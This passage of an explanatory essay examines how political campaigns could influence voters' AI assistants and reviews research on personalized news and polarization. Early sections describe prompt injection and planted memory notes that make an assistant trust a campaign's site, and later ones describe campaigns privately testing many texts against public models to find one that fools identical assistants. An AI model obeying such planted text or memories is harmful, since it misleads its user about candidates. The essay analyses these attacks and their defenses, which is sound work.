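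A campaign could copy the method. The voter might press a button to summarize her candidate's housing plan and get a good summary, while her assistant also saves a note that his website is a reliable source on housing. Weeks later, the assistant could rank the auditor's report below the campaign's reply because of that note. She would have no reason to connect the two events and would find the note only if she read through the assistant's memory.

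Hidden instructions work through prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in a page or message as an instruction. A language model receives the user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text. Developers can mark which part is the request and which is the material, but the model may still follow a command in the material. An attacker only needs to put text where the assistant will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a public comment.

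The damage a campaign could do depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only summarizes might omit a rival or praise a candidate, while one that also manages the inbox might unsubscribe the voter from the other campaign's emails or send a reply in her name.

Planting memories and hiding instructions are not forms of persuasion. A press aide who prepares a governor's morning clippings expects one-sided press releases and can discount them. But a forged note in the governor's handwriting, telling the aide to leave out a certain newspaper, would mislead the aide about what the governor wants, even if the newspaper is a bad one. Putting a campaign's commands to AI systems in plain view would make little difference, because the voter still wouldn't have given them. The Reuters and New York Times reports on campaigns' work with chatbots describe web pages, placements and posts, and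 neither reports that a campaign has planted memories or hidden instructions.

### Defenses and their costs

The assistant can cite a source for each claim and identify its type, as in "according to his campaign website." This adds a few words to a digest that has to be short. Its value also depends on the reader, and most users don't check links regularly. Citations can also create false confidence. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors.

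An assistant could give a newspaper's findings more weight than a candidate's description of himself. In Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall argues that an assistant should accept the user's values but check candidates' claims against their voting records and other evidence. Otherwise, he warns, any campaign with a competent web team can game the assistant. Someone still has to decide which outlets are independent, which can be hard with papers like *Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. The rule also hurts challengers who get no press coverage, and they may have the most to gain from an honest website.

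The assistant also needs access to independent reporting. Hall recommends licensing deals between publishers and AI companies, though these have so far mostly involved large outlets. He also wants election commissions or nonpartisan groups to publish party positions in a format that any AI system can read. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which compares voters' answers with the parties' positions, drew over 21 million users in 2021. A database of party positions is much harder to maintain for thousands of American local races, and it records what parties promise rather than what they have done.

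**Separating data from instructions.** Developers can train a model to follow commands only from the user and to treat web pages and emails as material to report on. They can also have one model read untrusted text but take no actions, while a second acts only on a limited report from the first. Training alone doesn't stop every attack, and using two models makes the assistant slower and more expensive. Both methods also make some legitimate requests harder, such as when the voter says "do what the county clerk's email asks" and the assistant has to take instructions from an email. Asking her to confirm each important action would help, though she may stop reading the requests if there are too many.

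**Asking before storing memories.** An assistant that asked before saving anything would block the planted note, provided the voter read the question. The questions may bother users less than companies fear. The 80 ChatGPT users in the study by Dash and colleagues had about 26 memory entries each on average, so asking about each one would not have been a daily nuisance. Newer systems revise their notes continually, which would mean many more questions. A company could limit the questions to notes that come from a web page or message, or that concern political views and trusted sources. The assistant could then save the voter's preference for short answers without asking, but it would need her permission to save a note to trust a candidate's website.

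### Advertising law and the machine reader

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900, which has applied since October 2025, governs the transparency and targeting of political advertising. It covers messages that someone prepares, places or disseminates "by any means," normally for payment, through in-house work or as part of an advertising campaign. The message must come from a political actor or someone acting on its behalf, or be designed and likely to influence an election, a vote or a law. The definition does not require a human reader, so a placement that a party buys on a news site would seem to count even if the party hopes that only chatbots will read it. Journalism is exempt only if nobody paid for the particular item, so the exemption would not cover a sponsored article.

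The duties fit machine readers less well. The publisher has to label the advertisement, say who sponsored it and provide a notice with details such as the amount paid. This information can appear correctly on the page and still be missing from the assistant's answer. The assistant's developer probably isn't a publisher of political advertising if nobody pays it to repeat the claim, so the news site may comply with the regulation while the voter learns nothing about the payment. The broad definition could also cover a data product that goes directly to AI companies, but there would be no public page to label.

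American federal rules have the same gap. They require a disclaimer when a political committee pays to place a message on someone else's website, but they don't require an assistant that summarizes the message to pass the disclaimer on. They also cover only federal elections, so a race for governor like Minogue's falls under state law. Planted memories and hidden instructions may not involve paid placement, so laws on deception, privacy or computer misuse are more likely to apply to them than advertising law.

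Lawmakers could close much of the gap without banning GEO. The EU regulation already calls for its transparency notices to be machine-readable where possible, which would let an assistant detect that someone had paid for a claim. A further rule could require the assistant to tell the user. The sentence about the 4,000 homes in the voter's digest would then include the words "paid for by his campaign."

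## When campaign agents and assistants persuade one another

A campaign agent is an AI system that communicates with voters or their assistants on a campaign's behalf. Unlike a web page, it can answer questions. Suppose the voter gets a text from her candidate's bot three days before the election, and her assistant takes the message. The two systems could then discuss the 4,000 homes while she is asleep.

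### From the campaign's case to the voter's report

The exchange would have six steps:

1. The campaign agent makes its case, for example that the candidate has built 4,000 homes.
2. The assistant identifies the sender as a campaign and checks the voter's settings to decide whether to reply.
3. It asks how many of the homes are finished and who counted them.
4. The campaign agent answers. It may also store the questions, because they show what this voter cares about.
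5. The assistant compares the answers with other sources, such as the auditor's report.
6. The voter gets a sentence or two in her digest, or nothing.

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms already have texting bots that can hold thousands of conversations at once, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Personal assistants can already read messages, search the web and write summaries. But campaigns built their bots to talk to people, and assistants that routinely cross-examine those bots for their users have only been proposed.

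A good report might tell the voter that the campaign claims 4,000 homes, that it gave no number when the assistant asked how many were finished, and that the auditor confirmed 1,500. It would be useful for her to know that the campaign didn't answer, and a leaflet couldn't have told her that. Even if the assistant reports nothing, the conversation can affect her, because the assistant may save a note about the candidate and use it in later digests. In *AI and Voter Engagement*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders point out that when one person's assistant inspires another's, "no human notices." They were writing about campaigns that ask supporters to recruit their friends, which works because the friends know each other.

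### Assistants as political proxies

In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Schneier and Sanders consider a larger role for assistants. In the near term, an assistant that knows its user's politics could advise her on donations, candidates and ballot measures, as some websites already do after asking a few questions. It would ask her only when her past behavior left her position unclear. They also suggest that voters might authorize a proxy to vote on their behalf, which they call far more speculative. Their most radical idea is a legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote on laws.

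They also warn that a proxy might misunderstand its user or the ballot question, favor the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. They worry most that if proxies do the arguing, people may lose the habit of forming political views through education, discussion and debate, and start to believe the proxy's version of what they think.

There is some evidence that a proxy can predict its user's choices. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between random pairs of 67 proposals from the two main candidates' programs. The study trained six language models on some of the choices and tested them on the rest. The models tended to predict better than a rule that assumed each person always sided with the candidate who shared their stated political orientation. This shows that a model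 can learn more than party loyalty, but predicting a choice between two written proposals is much easier than arguing with a campaign.

People may do little to supervise an AI agent that speaks for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public experiment on a website where AI agents interview their users and then join group deliberations while the users are away. Users can correct anything an agent has written in their name, and a weekly email invites them to check. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the site can't distinguish them from people who never looked.

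*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) takes the opposing position that AI should help citizens express their own views and understand one another's, instead of speaking for them. An assistant that questions a campaign and reports to the voter fits this position as long as it doesn't state opinions on the voter's behalf.

### How a campaign can persuade a voter who knows the odds

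Careful questioning helps less than one might expect if the campaign has chosen which evidence exists. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether a persuader can gain by designing the evidence even if the other person knows exactly how it was designed and reasons perfectly. In their example, a prosecutor decides which tests to run before a judge rules. The same numbers apply to a voter judging a housing plan.

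Suppose the voter thinks the plan has a 0.3 probability of being good, and will support it if that probability reaches 0.5. Without evidence, she never supports it. If she always learned the truth, she would support it 30% of the time.

The campaign can do better by commissioning a lenient study that is always favorable when the plan is good and favorable 3/7 of the time when it is bad. Out of 1,000 such plans, all 300 good ones and 300 of the 700 bad ones get favorable studies. A favorable study therefore raises the voter's probability that the plan is good to exactly 0.5, which is enough for her to support it. She supports 60% of the plans, although she knows that 70% are bad.

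The campaign can't persuade her in more than 60% of cases. If the study passed even one more bad plan, a favorable result would leave her just below 0.5 and she would ignore it. More generally, her beliefs after the study must average to her belief before it. Here she ends at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages to 0.3.

The study also doesn't make her decisions more accurate. Without it, she rejects every plan and is right 70% of the time. She is still right 70% of the time with it, because she wrongly accepts the 300 bad plans that pass.

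Suppose an honest assistant finds out the truth half the time, and is equally likely to do so whether the plan is good or bad. When it succeeds, she supports the plan 30% of the time. When it fails, she relies on the study and supports the plan 60% of the time. Overall, she supports the plan 45% of the time and is right 85% of the time.

| What the voter has | Supports the plan | Decides correctly |
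|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0% | 70% |
| The full truth | 30% | 100% |
| The campaign's study | 60% | 70% |
| The study, and an assistant that finds the truth half the time | 45% | 85% |
| An adapted study, and an assistant that exposes half of the bad plans but can't confirm good ones | 60% | 70% |

The last row shows why the assistant has to confirm true claims as well as find flaws. An assistant that only looks for flaws would expose 350 of the 700 bad plans. But a campaign that knew this could loosen its study until six in seven bad plans, or 600, passed. The assistant would catch half of those, and the other 300 would get through alongside the 300 good plans. The voter would again see favorable evidence with no known flaw 600 times, so the assistant would not have helped her.

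Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the campaign reports the study's result honestly. They show that a campaign free to hide or distort results would do no better with a voter who reasons correctly, because she would discount what it told her. The 60% is therefore an upper limit for such a voter, but a campaign could gain more by lying to a voter or an assistant that believes its claims.

### When rivals bring out the truth

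A rival campaign that wants the voter to reject the plan can't erase the first study, but it can commission its own. After the first study, she puts the probability that the plan is good at exactly 0.5, so a little more doubt is enough to make her reject it. The first campaign then has a reason to release stronger evidence for the good plans. As long as she remains uncertain, one of the two sides can gain by revealing more, so in the model she learns the full truth and supports the plan 30% of the time.

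Laboratory evidence supports part of this. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye compared one sender with two competing senders who revealed information in turn. The single sender used a noisy signal, as the theory predicts, and the two competitors together revealed more than the single sender did.

Competition works less well if each candidate has evidence only about their own plan. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that, in this case, each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, but disclosure becomes complete only as that number approaches infinity. An American race for governor usually has two serious candidates, which suggests that competition between them would not lead to full disclosure.

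Rivals may also share a reason to keep quiet, for example if the same developer has donated to both. Or only one side may have the facts. If the candidate's staff hold the construction records, his opponent can't commission a study of them.

The voter's own filter can also end the competition. If her assistant strictly enforces "nothing from the other party", she hears from only one campaign and is back at 60%. The assistant could keep the opponent's speeches out of her digest but still ask her candidate's agent, as its own question, about the opponent's best factual objection.

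### Experiments with models persuading models

The theory also assumes that the recipient weighs the evidence correctly, which language models often fail to do. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models argue over exam questions and contested claims. They counted how often the second model switched to the answer the first was promoting.

In one comparison, the persuader succeeded 46.3% of the time with its argument alone and 65.8% when it also sent its reasoning. But meaningless padding of the same length worked almost as well (62.3%), and repeating the conclusion worked best (70.9%). Content still mattered, because success fell to 32.4% when the researchers substituted another model's reasoning on the same question. A campaign agent could therefore win over an assistant by sending more text than an honest rival. Models were also easier to persuade on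 matters of opinion, which include many political questions, than on matters of fact. On factual questions, they resisted persuasion better when they reasoned before answering.

A campaign could also send many agents that all agree. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without labels describing the participants, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 17.4% when labels identified the seven as fellow AI assistants and 11.8% when labels identified them as human. Arbitrary labels also had an effect, as a model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from its own group 16.4% of the time and one from "Group Green" 4.2% of the time. Asking the models to reason first cut the rate without labels to 6.7% and removed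 most of the differences between groups.

In Solomon Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In the tests by Soffer and colleagues, such an ally from the other group instead raised the model's conformity to its own group to 21.4%. The study didn't test party labels, but if they worked the same way, a correct objection from the opponent's agent could make an assistant more likely to repeat her candidate's error.

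Having assistants debate one another might not solve the problem. *Silent Dissent* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which similar agents converged on the majority's answer even when it was wrong. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents that initially split four to three over whether spiders approach people. By the third round they had agreed on the wrong answer, and one agent had gone from 63% confidence in the right answer to 80% confidence in the wrong one.

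*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tests competition between persuaders. In each of 4,400 simulations, a network of 18 to 42 agents discussed one of 55 policy statements for ten rounds. In some simulations, one agent had instructions to promote the statement, and in others a second agent also argued against it. After each round, the researchers asked the other agents the same question to measure their positions.

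With one persuader, average positions generally moved toward it. With two, they ended much closer to the position the underlying model takes without any discussion. In the economic theory, competition leads to the truth. These results don't contradict the theory, since policy statements often have no true answer, but they suggest that two equally active campaigns could cancel each other out and leave the voter with whatever slant her assistant's developer built in. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a similar 2025 finding by Bandaru and colleagues that debates among models drifted to the left even when the researchers had assigned them opposing identities.

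The agents' messages rarely revealed that their positions had shifted. Only 0.18% of messages announced a reversal, and 12.4% softened a position. A voter who read the full transcript of her assistant's conversation with a campaign might not see that the campaign had influenced the assistant.

### A simulated election

*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) simulated a whole campaign on a social network modeled on Twitter. Two candidate agents competed for the votes of 16 voter agents, which ran on eight models. Each agent had scores on six political topics and five personality traits, and the two candidates had nearly opposite profiles. The agents could post, reply and like during nine simulated hours a day and vote each evening. A separate agent invented news, including scandals about the leading candidate on days 4 and 8.

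Over 11 simulations, the agents produced 43,037 posts and comments. Another model checked the messages for 25 persuasion techniques and found nearly all of the techniques in use. Appeals to credibility, emotion and logic were the most common. Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four of its races in one set of simulations but tied with GPT-4.1-mini in another, so the results don't establish that one model campaigns better.

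The voters' assigned politics appeared to have little effect on their votes. On average, voters were hardly more similar to the candidate they chose than to the other one, though Bao cautions that there were too few simulations to be sure. Some agents also began demanding "ink," apparently meaning signed, written promises, and repeated the demand to one another until most messages in the simulation were about it. "No ink, no vote" became a slogan. The demand was reasonable, but nobody had programmed the agents to make it.

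### What simulated voters can't show

Real voters rarely ignore their own politics, so the ElecTwit result is a reason not to use such simulations to predict elections. *FlockVote* (2025), itself a simulation of the 2024 US election, notes that simulated voters are known to have political and demographic biases, to change their answers when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, and sometimes to give different answers to an identical prompt even at the setting meant to prevent this.

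Language models also respond to persuasion differently from people. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) found that persuasion succeeded in the last one or two turns of artificial dialogues, but most often around the middle of human ones. In the human experiment that Soffer and colleagues adapted, 58% of people followed a wrong majority from their own group and 8% followed one from another group. The models averaged 16.7% and 7.6%. A campaign that tested its messages on simulated voters could badly misjudge how real voters would react.

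The same experiments are better evidence about assistants, because an assistant is a language model. But none of the persuaded agents had a user to protect, as a personal assistant would. An assistant told to check every campaign claim might resist persuasion better. Zhao and colleagues found that prompting models to look for manipulative arguments consistently made them more robust.

### One text and a million assistants

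Suppose a misleading text has a 1% chance of fooling any one assistant, and a million voters use assistants. If the assistants fail independently, about 10,000 users will be misled, and the number will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300. If all the assistants respond in the same way, there is a 99% chance that nobody is misled and a 1% chance that everybody is. The average number misled is 10,000 in both cases.

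The risk to an election is much greater when the assistants are identical than when they are independent. If it would take 50,000 misled voters to change the result, identical assistants would change it one time in a hundred, while independent ones would almost never change it.

Real markets are somewhere in between. If four different assistants each serve 250,000 of these voters and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 4%. A failure is more likely than with a single assistant, but it would usually affect only a quarter of the voters. If changing the result required affecting 500,000 voters, at least two assistants would have to fail at once, which has about a 0.06% chance of happening.

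This protection depends on the assistants being different from one another. In one deliberation on Habermolt, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is." Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the same. Opinions that the site's own agents wrote unsupervised averaged 0.745, and opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, averaged 0.747. Interviewing users about the specific topic lowered the figure to 0.649, though this is based on only 33 opinions. This suggests that several brands may offer less variety than their number implies, and that asking users what they think may add more, although similar writing doesn't prove that the agents would fall for the same trick.

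Assistants built on the same model aren't identical. Each has its own memory and instructions from its user, and models choose their words partly at random, so a text that fools one voter's assistant may not fool her neighbor's.

### Testing against the voter's own model

The example so far assumes the campaign sends one untested text. But the campaign can subscribe to the same public models that voters use and test its texts privately first. If each version has an independent 1% chance of working, a campaign that tries 300 versions has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and it then sends only that one. If the voters' assistants are identical, this testing raises the average number of misled users from 10,000 to about 950,000. Testing would not help against fully independent assistants, because a text that misled one copy would be no more likely to mislead the others.

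The campaign could account for differences between users by testing with invented voter profiles, as Miyazaki and Hall did in Japan. A campaign agent would also work faster than the cycle of checking answers and revising web pages described in the Minogue strategy deck, because it could try a new argument in every conversation and keep the ones that worked.

Companies can run the same search and repair the weaknesses they find. Unlike campaigns, they can also see when similar messages reach thousands of users at once. If the assistants share one model, a single repair protects every user. But the campaign can start testing again as soon as the repaired model is public, and a text that works for only the last two days before an election may be enough.

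A company could slow this down by limiting how many political questions one account may ask. Campaigns could get around the limit by opening more accounts, while independent researchers who follow the rules would find it harder to audit the assistant.

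## Whether personalized selection narrows news and polarizes people

Even if no campaign ever reaches the voter's assistant, her digest could still become one-sided. Suppose she opens stories that favor her candidate, the assistant learns to send more of them, and after a year she thinks worse of the other party than she did before. People who worry about filter bubbles usually have a story like this in mind. It contains three claims that need different evidence:

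1. Personalization narrows what people see. Researchers can test this by recording what a system shows its users and comparing it with a less personalized selection.
2. Narrower exposure changes opinions. Testing this takes an experiment that changes what some people see, at random, and then compares the groups' opinions.
3. The change lasts. Researchers have to survey people again after the selection has gone back to normal.

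A voter could read one-sided news for years without changing her mind, and if she did change it, the change might last only a week. Most of the evidence comes from social media feeds and search engines, which researchers have studied for much longer than AI assistants.

### What people see and what they choose

In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) recorded both what Google showed people and what they clicked. Studies of search engines often record only the clicks. Volunteers, 276 around the 2018 US election and 459 around the 2020 one, installed a browser extension that saved the search results on their screens. The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared it, to 1, if only Republicans did. They then compared the average strong Republican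 with the average strong Democrat.

| News sites compared | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Those in people's Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Those people visited from the results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All those people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in search results was about as large as the difference between The Washington Post and The New York Times. The gap in all the sites people visited was closer to the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. People's own choices were therefore more partisan than what Google showed them. Their search terms, age and other characteristics largely explained the small gap in results. However, the study scored whole sites, so it couldn't detect Google showing two people differently slanted articles from the same newspaper.

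Clicks are the more partisan of these two records. If the voter's search results are mixed but she mostly opens stories from her own side, an assistant that learns from her clicks could make her next digest more one-sided than an ordinary results page.

Social media feeds are more one-sided than search results, partly because people choose their friends. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American Facebook user in mid-2020 got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. But these figures cover all posts, including personal ones such as vacation photos. Political posts and news each made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

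Researchers can measure what an algorithm adds by comparing its feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook users with the chronological feed saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the algorithm had been narrowing their feeds somewhat. They also saw more untrustworthy content, which is a reason not to treat the chronological feed as the ideal.

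The feed algorithm on X, formerly Twitter, can widen what users see in one respect and narrow it in another. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts that the same users would see with and without the algorithm in 2023. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, the algorithm raised the conservative share from 5.4% to 9.3%. But across all users' feeds, it cut the share of posts by news organizations from 27% to 11%, and it promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other.

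Some news recommenders do narrow their selections. In the experiment with political sliders, for example, diversity fell whether or not users had the sliders.

### Experiments on Facebook and YouTube

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on a series of experiments. *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* (Savchuk, 2023) reports that Meta paid the research costs but had no right to approve the findings.

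Nyhan and colleagues ran the most direct test of the claim that narrow exposure changes opinions. For three months, they reduced posts from like-minded sources in the feeds of a random half of their 23,377 participants. The share of posts from like-minded sources fell to 36.2% in the changed feeds, compared with 53.7% in the control group. On a typical day, participants with changed feeds saw 92 of these posts instead of 143. Sources on the other side filled less than half of the gap, and politically neutral sources filled the rest.

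Showing participants fewer like-minded posts had no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including hostility toward the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Participants became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

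The chronological feed had no significant effect on polarization, other key attitudes or political knowledge over three months either, although people spent much less time on the platforms. A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to Savchuk, this made people know less about the news but had no other significant effect on their attitudes or knowledge.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a custom-built copy of YouTube's interface. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some people got balanced recommendations, two from each side, and others got slanted ones, three from the same side as the last video and one from the other.

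Liberals who got the slanted set chose a share of liberal videos that was 6 percentage points higher, and conservatives shifted about twice as much in the other direction. But their opinions hardly changed. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions came from one of the two minimum wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

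This was a mild treatment, since a shift of 6 to 12 points over five videos means less than one extra like-minded video per person. Moderates' opinions responded to whether their first video was liberal or conservative, so the videos could persuade. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Across all four experiments, Liu, Hu and colleagues found no substantial effect on political attitudes. They caution that sessions averaged only 23 minutes, so the results don't rule out effects from months of viewing or on a few susceptible people.

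### Experiments on X

Gauthier and colleagues, working without X's cooperation, paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the algorithm was new to them.

Among these users, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed:

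- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of it. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these views among people who had already been using it. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility toward the other party.

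Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, instead changed the type of political post people saw. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. The experiment, later published in *Science*, lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal use followed by seven of reranking. Its 1,256 participants were all Democrats or Republicans.

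Among 727 participants, the half who had hostile posts pushed far down their feeds ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among 529 others, the half who got additional hostile posts ended up 2.5 degrees colder than their control group. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to three years or more of change in American society. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true warming could be from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

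A much longer test found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. According to Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible*, one alternative added factual news from ideologically diverse sources, and another promoted posts with support from both parties. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees. About 17,000 people had installed the necessary browser extension, but many removed it within a week, so the result applies to those willing to keep it.

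### Why the results differ

| Study | Change to what people saw | Duration | Hostility toward the other party | Views on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | 3 months | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Liu, Hu and colleagues | Slanted recommendations | 23 minutes | No consistent effect | Mostly none |
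| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | No significant effect | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer | Not a main outcome |

Differences in what each experiment changed explain much of the disagreement. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello presents the result of Piccardi and colleagues as a direct challenge to the Meta studies. Walter Quattrociocchi, another computer scientist, argues in the same article that it helps to reconcile them. He thinks changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while removing hostility has a measurable effect. The size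 of the changes supports his view. Nyhan and colleagues' change reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, while Piccardi and colleagues reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91%.

The platforms also differ in how much politics they carry. On Facebook, a large change in the feed altered only a small amount of political content. On X, about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, and the algorithm tilted the selection toward conservative content for everyone. An algorithm that promoted each user's own side might instead push people in opposite directions, and these shifts could cancel out in the average.

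The results also depend on whether an experiment adds something to people's feeds or removes it. Both Meta experiments removed something from the feeds of people who had used the platform for years. Nyhan and colleagues chose not to add like-minded posts for ethical reasons, and warned that an increase might raise polarization more than a decrease would reduce it. Gauthier and colleagues found a political effect when they switched X's algorithm on, but not when they switched it off. Guess and colleagues also found no political effect when they switched the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram.

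Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts it had led them to, so they still saw much of the same content.

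This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users, for example in how much they like to be in control. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured.

The studies also disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that views on current events are easier to change than party loyalty or hostility. If they had measured only hostility, they would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect.

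### Whether the changes last

None of these experiments tracked people's opinions for months after their feeds returned to normal. Nyhan and colleagues surveyed participants while the changed feed was still running, and Liu, Hu and colleagues surveyed theirs right after the last video. Piccardi and colleagues waited one day. Their participants reported less anger and sadness while scrolling the calmer feed, but this difference was no longer significant in the final survey.

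The list of accounts people follow is the best evidence of a lasting change, but it shows what they will keep seeing and not whether their beliefs will stay changed. The effect on opinion doesn't seem to build up quickly. The six-month experiment found a smaller average change than the one-week experiment, although the two used different rankings and measured warmth differently.

An assistant's user profile could have the same effect as a list of followed accounts. Suppose the voter's assistant has recorded for a year which commentators she trusts and which she dislikes. If she then tells it to stop learning from her clicks, the old notes remain and might keep her digest slanted. She would also have to delete the notes, just as a user of X would have to unfollow the activists.

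### AI answers at The Washington Post

The most direct evidence on AI comes from an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its website from October 1 to November 7, 2024, with 37,561 readers who used its search box. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed the experiment in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. The control group got an ordinary list of articles, while the other group also got an AI answer above the list, which summarized and cited up to five articles from the Post's archive.

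Lee and colleagues sorted the archive into 58 topics and measured three things. The first was shared information, meaning material on the 14 topics that the most readers in the control group had read about. The second was concentration, or how evenly a reader's consumption was spread over topics. They expressed it as an effective number of topics, calculated as

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

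where pᵢ is the share of the reader's consumption on topic i. Someone who divides her reading equally among four topics scores 4. Someone who spends 70% on one topic and 10% on each of three others scores about 2.6. The third was popularity, which includes the share of consumption that went to the ten most popular topics.

The AI group consumed 69% more shared information per reader. The results below depend heavily on whether an AI answer counts as information the reader consumed.

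| Measure | Control group | AI group, articles and answers | AI group, articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers reached by shared information | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Share on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |

Readers had more information in common even as their attention spread to less popular topics, because they consumed more of everything. Shared information rose by 69%, but information on the other 44 topics rose by 95%, so the shared part fell from about 50% to 46% of the total.

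Shared information rose by 69%, and AI answers account for 98% of that increase. If only opened articles count, the AI group's reading was no broader than the control group's, and shared information reached slightly fewer readers. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as equal to an article as soon as it appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read it. If an answer counted as half an article, the increase would shrink to about 35%. The total number of words readers opened or received rose by only 14%.

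The researchers also inferred an answer's topics from the articles it cited. The increase in breadth is partly a result of this method, because an answer based on five articles will usually cover more topics than one article does. It is also partly real, since a reader who gets a summary of five articles receives information from articles she might never have opened. Breadth increased in every check, but the amount varied. With a different grouping of topics, for instance, the effective number rose by 0.32 instead of 0.97.

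The figures for the number of topics and the share on popular topics include only readers with at least two items, such as one opened article and one AI answer. Because 61% of the AI group but only 30% of the control group met this threshold, the two sets of readers may not be comparable. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the same number of items for each reader, and the AI group's consumption was still broader.

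### From a search box to an assistant with memory

The experiment is good evidence that AI answers don't automatically limit readers to a few subjects. A personal assistant could likewise broaden a digest by drawing on five articles for a paragraph that would otherwise summarize one. But the Post's tool differed from the voter's assistant in ways that matter for filter bubbles.

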